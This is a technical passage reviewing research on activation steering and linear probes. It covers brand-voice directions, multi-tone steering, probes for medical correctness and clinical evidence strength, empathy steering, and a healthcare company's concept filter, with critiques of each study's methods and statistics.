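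The bank should also include both good and bad news in each voice. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by describing the same events in four tones, each with a positive and a negative outcome. To get a direction for one tone, it takes the hidden state for each text in that tone, subtracts the average over all four tones for the same event and outcome, then averages the results. With only two voices, this gives half the difference in means. Its steering test checks whether the tone changes and whether positive outcomes stay positive and negative ones stay negative. The bank needs the same check, because making a refusal warmer must not turn it into an acceptance.

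The off-brand replies shouldn't all have the same fault. If they are all bureaucratic, a reply full of jokes might score well. But opposite faults can cancel out when they are averaged. Suppose on-brand replies have a formality of 0, bureaucratic ones 2 and jokey ones −2. With equal numbers of bureaucratic and jokey replies, the off-brand average is also 0, so the difference in means has no formality component and the score misses both faults. The bank could instead compute a direction from the jokey replies to the bureaucratic ones, and flag any reply that scores far from the on-brand average on either side.

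Finally, the bank fits the direction on the 320 replies about four of its product lines and tests it on the 80 replies about the fifth, mortgages. A large drop in AUROC would suggest that the direction relies on words or phrases specific to those four products.

### Published copy against support tickets

Using the bank's published copy as positives and its customers' support tickets as negatives would be much easier, but the resulting direction would also capture differences in topic, format and sentiment, and between a company and its customers. The copy describes benefits in polished paragraphs, while the tickets describe problems, often in haste and in the first person.

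Suppose the copy scores 1 unit higher than the tickets on voice and 2 units higher on each of topic, format and sentiment, so Δ = (1, 2, 2, 2). The cosine of this direction with the voice axis is 1/√13 = 0.28. An on-brand reply to a complaint that matches the tickets on everything but voice scores 0.28 above the average ticket, while published copy scores 3.61 above it. With a threshold at the midpoint, 1.80, the bank would flag the reply as off-brand. Holding out mortgages wouldn't reveal the problem, because mortgage brochures differ from mortgage complaints in the same ways.

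In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) try to do without matched texts. They fine-tune a model on texts in one style, run the same text through the original and tuned models, and subtract one set of hidden states from the other. The content largely cancels, as it does in minimal pairs. But like any other method, this can't separate style from topic if the two always occur together in the training texts.

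Their results also show how much the choice of tokens matters for style. The table gives difficulty scores out of 10 for explanations Qwen2.5-7B wrote when they steered it towards complex or simple language.

| Method | Towards complex | Towards simple |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, without averaging over tokens | 5.37 | 4.18 |
| Difference in means, averaged over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 |

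Averaging over tokens widened the range from 1.2 points to 5.2, while the rest of the method added only 0.5. This makes sense if style is spread throughout the text. However, with Causal-Steer, scientific accuracy fell from 8.59 for complex explanations to 6.85 for simple ones, and from 7.44 to 4.06 on Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this drop may come from leaving out detail, but a bank with a plain voice should check that simpler replies are still correct.

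### When a model reads a tone word differently

The editors could save time by asking a model to write the on-brand replies from a description such as "warm and enthusiastic", but the model may not use those words as the editors do. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) built a thesaurus based on how such words affect a model's output. For each word, they had the model write texts with the word in the prompt. They then calculated how the representation of the same prompt without the word would have to change to make those texts more probable. Averaging these changes over 100 prompts gives one vector per word, and two words whose vectors have a high cosine similarity should have similar effects.

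They looked for pairs of words with similar vectors that human annotators didn't expect to go together, then tested the pairs on new prompts. When they asked Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" text, GPT-4 judged the result more "dishonest" than the ordinary version 97% of the time. In an enthusiastic article about the James Webb Space Telescope, the model presented water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars as a mind-boggling new finding. GPT-4 also judged "humorous" texts more "inaccurate" every time, and "witty" texts from Mistral 7B more "disrespectful" 98% of the time.

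These are among the worst cases found by a search for bad ones. For Llama, the pairs that the method found succeeded 80% of the time on average, but pairs chosen only because people didn't expect them to go together still reached 48%. The judge therefore often found an unwanted quality even without help from the thesaurus, which makes the 97% less striking than it looks. Both models are also small and old.

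*Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs* (2024) found that people and GPT agreed closely on which sentences sound "joyful" or "pleased", but much less on "proud" and "apologetic". The disagreement over "apologetic" matters for a brand such as a bank, which has to apologise fairly often.

This is a reason to start from examples that editors wrote or approved instead of a list of adjectives. But if a model wrote the on-brand replies and exaggerated in them, an editor who reads only for tone might approve them, and the direction would then include exaggeration. Someone other than the editor should check the facts in both sets of replies.

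### Steering emotion and readability

In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that style directions can steer a model. They computed each direction by subtracting the average hidden state for all other styles from the average for the target style. Their datasets were positive and negative restaurant reviews, Reddit comments expressing six emotions, and lines of Shakespeare with modern translations. Probes on the hidden states of Alpaca-7B separated positive from negative reviews with an AUROC of at least 0.97 from the third layer onwards, and results for the other two datasets were similar.

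The steering test used 49 questions that invite an opinion and 50 with a factual answer. Steering changed the sentiment of the opinions but had no notable effect on the factual answers. Questions such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" or "When does the bank open?" leave little room for style. The bank should therefore measure steering on its own mix of questions, since a test on open-ended ones could exaggerate the effect.

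Diallo and colleagues later checked whether people notice the difference. They steered a version of Llama-3-8B towards each of the six emotions at eight strengths and collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. A strength of about 0.15 reliably made the emotion stronger and kept the text comprehensible. They measured the effect with partial eta squared, which is the variation in ratings due to steering strength as a share of that variation plus random error. It was 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear but only 0.042 for surprise. Surprise had more than six times as many examples as disgust or fear, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap.

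Automatic ratings of text quality correlated with people's ratings at 0.776 on average, but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. Before relying on an LLM judge, a bank should compare the judge's ratings for the intended voice with those of its own editors.

### Several tones at once

A bank's voice may combine several tones, such as cautious, empathetic and concise. Averaging the vectors for these tones dilutes each one. If three vectors of length 1 are at right angles, their average has a component of only 1/3 along each.

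Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, propose K-Steering as an alternative. They train one small neural network to recognise all the tones from a hidden state. During generation, they calculate which small change to the hidden state would most increase the network's scores for the chosen tones, and move the state in that direction. The direction therefore depends on the current hidden state.

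The K-Steering experiments covered six tones and three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. A separate classifier on the final layer measured how much the probability of the chosen tones rose. For single tones, it rose by 0.17 to 0.46 with K-Steering and by 0.11 to 0.24 with difference-in-means vectors. For three tones at once, it rose by only 0.07 to 0.09 with K-Steering and by 0.00 to 0.04 with averaged vectors. The paper claims that K-Steering beat averaged vectors for every model and number of tones, but its table shows averaging ahead for two tones on Mistral, by 0.12 to 0.09.

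An LLM judge's ratings supported K-Steering less than the classifier's scores did. Oozeer and colleagues gave the judge the combinations for which the classifier's scores differed most between the methods. For three tones, the judge preferred averaging on two of the three models. The classifier has the same design as the network that does the steering, which may bias its scores towards K-Steering.

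K-Steering preserved knowledge better than averaged vectors did. On a small sample of general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.2-3B answered 57.3% correctly both without steering and with K-Steering towards cautious and empathetic responses, but 43.9% with averaged vectors.

### Attention heads that carry style

Steering might do less damage if it changed only the parts of the model that produce style. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts using six personas, including humorous, passionate and "loser". For each persona, they computed a difference-in-means vector from prompts with and without instructions to adopt it, then traced where in the model the vector arose.

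In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the persona vector changed direction sharply at one attention layer and stayed stable afterwards. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the layer's persona vector is the sum of one contribution from each head. Izawa and colleagues scored each head by the dot product of its contribution with the total. These scores add up to the squared length of the total, so each score measures how much of the vector comes from that head. Each model had three heads that scored high for every persona.

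Switching off these heads sharply reduced the personas, while switching off random heads didn't. Adding the persona vector only to these heads also kept the text more coherent than adding it to the whole hidden state. Izawa and colleagues measured the average persona score, out of 100, that each method could reach while coherency stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this score was 60.7 with the three heads, but 17.8 or 29.6 with the whole hidden state, depending on where in the layer they added the vector. Using the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 combinations of persona and steering direction on Qwen, and in 9 of 12 on Llama.

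The usual tests of damage missed much of the problem. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity didn't reliably predict this incoherence either.

These personas are cruder than most brand voices, and they came from instructions instead of a company's texts. Larger models may also spread style across more layers, since Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had such heads in several layers.

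### Directions for individual writers

The closest published work to brand voice may be on individual people's writing styles. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed a vector for each user from the user's own texts and GPT-3.5's answers to the same requests. They steered Llama-2-7B with each user's vector and compared the output with what that user had written.

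The table gives METEOR scores, which measure overlap in wording on a scale from 0 to 1. Retrieval puts two of the user's most relevant past texts in the prompt.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | Fine-tuning per user | Style vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.295 | 0.292 | 0.293 | 0.297 |
| Product reviews | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.157 | 0.180 |
| Tweets | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.304 |

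The vector was best on all three tasks, though only very slightly on abstracts. It also needed about 0.01 MB of storage per user, compared with 17 MB for fine-tuning. This saving matters more to an agency with thousands of clients than to one bank.

Overlap in wording is an imperfect measure of style because it also rises when two texts have the same content. One user often wrote headlines such as "Tips for…" and "What Parents Need to Know". The pieces of text closest to this user's vector included a colon, "ips" and "for", so the vector captured a headline format at least as much as a voice.

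Probes distinguished users' texts from GPT-3.5's with an AUROC above 0.85 at every layer. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents each user's style, but a probe that only distinguished people from GPT-3.5 would get the same result. Testing one user's texts against another's would show which explanation is right. The bank could likewise test its own replies against a competitor's replies to similar questions.

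Zhang and colleagues also point out that a single vector may blend the styles of a person's formal emails and casual posts. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) clusters each user's texts and computes a vector for each cluster. A bank might need separate vectors for letters and chats. If these have a low cosine similarity, either the bank has more than one voice or the vectors mostly reflect format.

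### Style guides and fine-tuning

An alternative to steering is to put a style guide in the prompt. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025, in the Findings of EACL 2026) compared the two approaches on summaries by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The study computed a difference-in-means vector for each property from 100 matched pairs. The table shows average scores for the 1-billion-parameter Llama on news articles. Steering aimed for simpler text, which has a lower readability score.

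| Method | Sentiment | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 | 6.00 |
| Prompt for positive or simple text | 0.27 | 5.00 |
| Steering, strength 1 | 0.20 | 4.94 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.79 | 5.40 |

Steering could shift sentiment much further than prompting could, but it had no clear advantage on readability, which is closer to style than sentiment is. On larger models, the two methods were about equally strong overall. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries, while steering at strengths above 2 led to invented facts and then to repetition. Invented facts were more common when steering for sentiment than for readability.

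Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. On Gemma 12B, shifting sentiment by 0.5 took a steering strength of about 1.5 with steering alone, but a strength of only 0.5 with a matching prompt. If the bank's style guide works but not strongly enough, adding a weak steering vector may be safer than replacing the guide with a strong vector.

The other option is fine-tuning, which Marquardt and Brule (2025) report, in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, beat a system prompt at making models sound conversational, even with only 100 training examples. Both work at a company, Restack, and they targeted a generic spoken tone instead of a brand's voice. They didn't test steering, but fine-tuning did better than simple steering vectors on AxBench. The bank's contrast set already contains 160 on-brand replies outside the mortgage line, so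 it could fine-tune a model on these and compare it with prompting and steering on the mortgage questions.

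## Clinical appropriateness and clinical evidence

A reply is clinically appropriate if it suits the patient's situation, which includes their condition, other illnesses, medicines and age, and how urgent the problem is. Medical advice that helps one patient can harm another, so nobody can judge clinical appropriateness from the reply alone. A bank's brand voice, by contrast, should be much the same for every customer.

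Clinical appropriateness may also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presented the same clinical facts to 41 language models in three versions, as if the question came from the patient, from a relative or other carer, or from a clinician treating the patient. It found that the recommendations changed with the asker, and that many models gave clinicians a consultation but gave everyone else hedged, simplified advice. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since a clinician can use information that a worried parent can't. The study doesn't establish which answers were appropriate, because its ratings of the treatment options also came from models.

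### Truth, evidence, politeness and refusal

The advice "Drink about three litres of water a day" suits someone who keeps getting kidney stones, but it could endanger someone with advanced heart failure whose doctor has told them to limit fluids, because the extra fluid can build up in the lungs.

"Drinking more water helps to prevent kidney stones" is just as true when the heart patient reads it, and the same trials support it, so the two cases don't differ in truth or evidence. The best available advice for a rare disease may rest on a handful of case reports and still be appropriate.

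Clinical appropriateness is also separate from politeness and refusal. Someone with crushing chest pain should be told "Call an ambulance now", however curt that sounds, rather than given a warm paragraph about rest. Declining to give medical advice would leave that person without help. The appropriateness direction that von Rütte and colleagues computed in 2024 concerned harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about medicine.

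The closest medical studies test related concepts, such as medical correctness, strength of evidence and empathy. None tests appropriateness itself, which would require clinicians to judge whether each reply suits a particular patient.

### One sentence, two patients

If a model is given only the reply, its hidden states for the advice about water are the same for every patient. The projection scores are therefore also the same, and no threshold can separate the safe case from the dangerous one. If every reply in a test set appears once with a patient it suits and once with a patient it endangers, any direction used to score the reply alone has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

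This can be hard to see in ordinary records. If 100 people receive the advice about water and it suits 95 of them, a score that always rates it appropriate is right 95% of the time but wrong for the five people the check should protect.

Scoring the patient and the reply separately and adding the scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a second reply, "Keep to a litre and a half of fluid a day", suits the heart patient but not the person with kidney stones. The scores of the two appropriate combinations add up to the same total as those of the two inappropriate ones, so the appropriate combinations can't both score higher than the inappropriate ones. As with the earlier example of requests and refusals, the representation needs a term for the combination. The model therefore has to process the patient's message and the reply together, and the direction has to use a token that comes after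 both.

Even this fails if the heart patient asks about kidney stones and never mentions their heart, because the model then receives the same conversation in both cases. The appropriate reply may be to ask about other conditions first.

A contrast set for appropriateness could take many pairs of patients, with two replies for each pair that are each appropriate for only one of the patients, and include all four combinations of patient and reply. Neither the patient nor the reply alone would then predict the label, so the reply's length, tone and topic couldn't either. Testing on conditions absent from the training examples would show whether the direction captures more than a list of known dangers.

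### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians can disagree about a text even when they have the same information. In *ctELM*, two physicians rated 60 plain-language summaries of medical abstracts for simplicity, accuracy, completeness and relevance, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.52. A third of the summaries came from a group that earlier raters had scored badly. Including these makes agreement easier, so the correlation among ordinary summaries may well be lower.

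Disagreement between physicians limits how accurate any score can appear. Suppose each physician's rating is the sum of a shared opinion and independent noise, the noise is the same size for every physician, and two physicians' ratings have a correlation of 0.52. A score that matched the shared opinion exactly would then have a correlation of √0.52 = 0.72 with one physician's ratings, 0.83 with the average of two physicians' ratings, and 0.90 with the average of four.

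The same applies to yes-or-no labels. Suppose half the cases are truly appropriate and each clinician mislabels 15% of cases at random. Two clinicians would agree on 74.5% of cases. A perfectly accurate score would have an AUROC of 0.85 against one clinician's labels, so a direction that reached 0.80 would be close to the limit.

As with the editors' labels, consistent disagreement harms a direction more than random disagreement does. Some clinicians send more people to hospital than others, and if the most cautious one labels most of the heart cases, the direction will partly reflect whether a conversation is about the heart. Several clinicians should therefore label each conversation, or each clinician should at least label the same mix of cases.

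Labelling each reply with the share of clinicians who approved it would preserve how close the case was, which a majority vote discards. Close cases are also worth reviewing, because the clinicians may have made different assumptions about something the patient left out.

### Medical correctness

The closest test to appropriateness uses a question and its answer together. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and internet slang. They then asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer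 was medically correct, and trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

The probes had a mean AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in textbook prose. Changing the writing style lowered it by 0.095 on average, and changing the medical specialty by 0.031. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, it fell by 0.21, which left the four models between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting those questions in MedQA's format didn't help. Mishra and colleagues suspect the drop comes from how examiners wrote the wrong answers. The results for the four styles are slightly inflated, because they come from the layer that did best on the test questions.

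The probes were also tested on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. Their AUROC was 0.695 and 0.680 for the two larger models but only 0.606 and 0.542 for the smaller ones.

Two of the failures are particularly relevant to patients. The probes tended to reject correct sentences that contained a negation, and a lot of safety advice contains one, such as "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin". The best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style, so a threshold set on textbook prose could be useless for patients' messages. Mishra and colleagues warn that an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 is too low for monitoring the safety of replies to patients.

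Many MedQA questions describe a patient, so the right answer is in a sense the appropriate one. But the labels come from an exam key, and a real reply can recommend the right treatment and still leave out a warning or fail to convey urgency. Each pair also keeps the patient fixed and changes the answer, so a probe might succeed partly by recognising the kind of wrong answers examiners write. Keeping the answer fixed and changing the patient would rule this out.

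### Strength of clinical evidence

The strength of evidence is how well research supports a claim. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tests whether models represent this strength internally and whether they can output it. Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources, of which 20,611 have a grade of high, moderate, low or very low. He ran the claims through 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. For each model, he trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the claim's last token and tested it on 3,093 held-out claims.

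The table gives the AUROC for each grade against the rest, averaged over the grades. The figures are medians over the 22 models, except for the classifier that uses only words.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 71.8% |
| Hidden states, shuffled labels | 44.8% |
| Words alone | 78.9% |
| Hidden states, within a single source | 59.9% |
| Hidden states, new clinical topics | 58.0% |
| Hidden states, new grading framework | 52.0% |

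When he asked the models to state the grade, they chose the right one 22.2% of the time without examples and 21.8% with eight examples, compared with 25% for random guessing. The probes chose the right grade about 47% of the time. These comparisons exclude models that gave no usable answers, including six of the 22 in the test without examples.

The gap of about 25 percentage points exaggerates how much information the models contain but leave out of their stated grades. About 49% of the test claims are graded "low", so always answering "low" would be slightly more accurate than the probes. The probes had also learned the grading scheme from 14,425 labelled claims. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because a high score doesn't require information about how common each grade is. The median correlation was 0.342 for the probes. For the stated grades, it was −0.034 without examples and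 0.075 with them, so they contained almost no information about the labels.

The labels are a rough measure of evidence. About 96% of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, a database in which a program estimates each trial's risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh graded the best quarter of these claims "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low". Only 346 claims have grades from expert panels, which were two US task forces, one on preventive care and one on community health. So a model that disagreed with the labels could sometimes have been right about the evidence.

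### Vocabulary and transfer

The classifier that used only words and short runs of characters beat the probes trained on every model's hidden states. Adding the hidden states to that classifier's score lowered AUROC by 5.6 points on average. Extra information can't make an ideal classifier worse, so the combined classifier must have overfitted, and a better-tuned probe might have scored above 71.8%.

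Overfitting may also explain why the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest AUROC, at 75.7%, while the 14-billion-parameter version reached only 70.4%. The larger model's hidden states have 5,120 numbers, compared with 1,024 in the smaller one's, which makes it easier for a classifier to overfit. Tayebi Arasteh suggests instead that small models stay closer to surface word statistics, which a linear probe can read easily.

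The probes beat a classifier based on length, hedging and word frequency by 11.3 points, so the vocabulary that predicts the grade includes more than cautious wording. But probes trained on two of the three grading frameworks barely beat chance when tested on the third. For new topics, AUROC ranged from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. It was high where a topic's claims came mainly from one source with a typical grade, so the probe could succeed by recognising the source.

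The claims graded "high" show how easy this can be. Of the 513, 395 are medical reversals, standard practices that a later trial overturned. Their median length is 130 words, compared with 9 to 24 for the other sources. If the probes separated the "high" claims almost perfectly, they would need to average only about 62% on the other three grades to reach 71.8% overall. This fits the 59.9% they achieved within a single source.

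### Evidence and truth

A well-supported claim can turn out to be false, so a direction for evidence strength should differ from one for truth. In the full collection of claims, the two looked closely related, because the evidence direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2%. Tayebi Arasteh then built a balanced set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each evidence grade. On that set, the AUROC fell to 50.4%, and the two directions were at right angles. He concludes that the models represent evidence strength separately from truth.

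This conclusion needs better data. The balanced set has only two grades, and they come from different sources. The "low" claims are almost all findings from single trials, while the "high" ones are reversals and official recommendations. The probes separated the grades with an AUROC of 99.9%, probably by detecting the source, and there is no reason to expect a direction for the source to predict truth. Even two random directions would be nearly at right angles.

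Some of the truth labels are doubtful too. The reversals are labelled "false" because each is supposed to state the old belief. But the example the paper prints in full correctly reports that locked storage boxes did not reduce pesticide poisoning, and ends by calling this a reversal.

### Steering stated certainty

Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the grade direction affects a model's stated certainty. In six models, he added the direction at a range of strengths to the hidden state at the claim's last token, and measured how much the stated certainty changed as the strength increased. He did the same with three random directions of equal length.

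The grade direction changed stated certainty no more than random directions did. The average difference in slope was −0.456 (p = 0.393 after correction for multiple tests), and the grade direction had the larger slope in three of the six models. With so few models, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But if the direction mostly reflects the vocabulary of different sources, there is little reason to expect it to change certainty.

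### Flagging weak claims

A signal based on vocabulary can still help people decide what to check first. Tayebi Arasteh trained a second set of probes to separate claims graded low or very low from the rest, and the probes' median AUROC was 69.2%. A reviewer who has time to check only some of the claims can use the ranking without knowing why it works, as long as the claims resemble the training data. A word classifier would do about as well without access to a model's hidden states.

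The benefit is small in this collection because 73% of the test claims are weak. Flagging every claim would be 73% accurate, while the probes' median accuracy was 70.6%. If the scores of the weak claims and of the other claims are normally distributed with the same variance, the 20 most suspicious claims out of 100 would include about 18 weak ones, compared with 15 in a random 20. About 10 of the 20 that looked best supported would still be weak. The ranking can help reviewers decide which claims to check first, but every claim still needs a check before use.

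It would also fail when the wording no longer reflects the strength of the evidence. If a language model rewrites all the claims in its own style, much of the vocabulary that distinguished the sources could disappear. New evidence can also make a score outdated, since a sentence about a drug gets the same score before and after a large trial refutes it. The strength of evidence, like appropriateness, depends on something outside the sentence, so a check that accounts for new trials has to look up the research.

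### Empathy and therapeutic tone

Tone is the part of a clinical reply that most resembles brand voice, and several studies have tried to steer it. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, divided empathy into acknowledging someone's feelings, showing understanding of their situation, and asking questions that invite them to say more. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each component from 100 replies that had it and 100 that didn't, then steered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

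At layer 15, steering with each direction raised the score for its own component in every model, as rated from 0 to 2 by a classifier. But steering could also lower other components. On Llama, steering towards questions raised the score for questions by 0.57 and lowered the one for acknowledging feelings by 0.225. The directions for questions and understanding had cosines between −0.45 and −0.53, so steering towards one steers away from the other. A company that steers its model to ask patients more questions should check that it still acknowledges their feelings and shows understanding.

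An LLM judge confirmed the effects on feelings and questions, but the effects it found on understanding were small and inconsistent. Ha and colleagues point out that only human raters could show whether people find the replies more empathic. The researchers also removed posts that mentioned suicide or self-harm because these often trigger refusals or standard safety messages, but an unsuitable reply could do the most harm in those conversations.

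*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) defines empathy more situationally, as willingness to set aside a requested task to help someone in need. Its directions detected this willingness with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00, and their scores correlated at 0.71 with the models' behaviour. Steering succeeded 61.7% of the time in one model and 65.3% in another. In a third, steering towards empathy succeeded 94.4% of the time, but steering away from it made the output break down. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) also reports that steering with directions that detect empathy changes automated empathy scores only partially at best.

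Steering may change a model's vocabulary more than its understanding of the patient. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), which covers mental health consultations, the vector works largely by raising the probability of words that match the target emotion. When a user described exhaustion and boredom, the steered reply used words such as "exhausting" and "empty", which may help some people but not others.

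Word counts can't show whether a reply is clinically appropriate. *Conversations* (2025) steers emotional support by adding a difference-in-means vector to the last 15 tokens of the prompt, and evaluates the replies with automated measures, including a list of words related to empathy. A reply full of such words would score well on that measure even if it missed signs of an emergency. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) also adds its vectors only to the last few tokens, and suggests that this method could improve empathy in sensitive settings such as mental health dialogue. A test in that setting would need clinicians to rate safety separately from warmth.

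### Changing the patients in a trial

*ctELM* also computed directions for patients' sex and age, using embeddings of clinical trial abstracts. For sex, the researchers collected 25 abstracts about men or boys and 25 about women or girls, excluding conditions and procedures specific to one sex. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each abstract with the sex reversed and checked the results by hand. Each side therefore had 25 real and 25 rewritten abstracts, so the direction couldn't simply reflect GPT-4o's writing style. They built the set for children and older adults the same way.

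They fitted a linear SVM to each set and added the resulting direction to the embeddings of other trials. They then turned the altered embeddings into abstracts with a version of Llama-3.1-8B they had trained for this. Adding the direction at a strength of about 1 changed the participants in the generated abstracts completely from one sex or age group to the other. Lower strengths produced a mixture, including trials with both sexes and participants of intermediate ages. The abstracts stayed fairly close in meaning to the altered embeddings, though less so at full strength.

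The altered trials also remained plausible. When GPT-4o had to choose between a real abstract and a generated one, it mistook the generated one for real 38% of the time after a change of sex and 40% after a change of age, both at a strength of 0.5, compared with 39% without any change.

A plausible trial may still be clinically inappropriate. For example, the age direction could turn a trial of a drug in older adults into a convincing trial of the same drug in children, without any check that the drug is safe for children. *ctELM* warns that such changes could introduce groups with special legal protections, such as children or pregnant women, and calls for involving clinicians and bioethicists in any practical use. The same technique could help test appropriateness if clinicians judged whether the treatment still suited the altered patients.

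### A company's account of concept filters

At least one healthcare company, Infinitus, says it uses concept directions in its products. Infinitus analyses healthcare phone calls, and it describes a filter for mentions of a patient's death. Its published account includes no independent evaluation.

The system has two stages. An LLM judge first picks out passages that might mention a death. It catches most real mentions but also raises false alarms over phrases such as "burial estate plan", which may be a transcription error for the name of an insurance plan. The second stage embeds each passage the judge picked out, computes its projection score, and rejects it if the score is too low.

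Infinitus trained the direction on about 100 hand-labelled passages and some key phrases. The negatives were ordinary calls and earlier false alarms. The company says the filter removed 95.65% of the judge's false alarms while maintaining recall, the share of real mentions caught. It gives no counts, but 22 out of 23 would produce that figure. If the sample was that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to nearly 100%.

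The company also shuffled the labels 200 times, and none of the resulting directions separated the groups as well as the real one did. This test rules out only chance, so it doesn't by itself support the company's conclusion that the direction is a stable axis of meaning that generalises beyond the training set. The filter missed a few real mentions that used unfamiliar terms, such as "involuntary disenrollment", so it still depends partly on wording.

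This is much easier than judging appropriateness, because whether a passage mentions a death doesn't depend on which patient is listening. It is also narrow enough for people to label consistently. But a second filter can't recover real mentions that the judge missed, and it may discard some that the judge caught. If the judge catches 98% of real mentions and the filter keeps 97% of those, the system catches about 95%. Reviewers who see only the alarms won't notice the other 5%, so someone also has to read a sample of the calls the system rejected.
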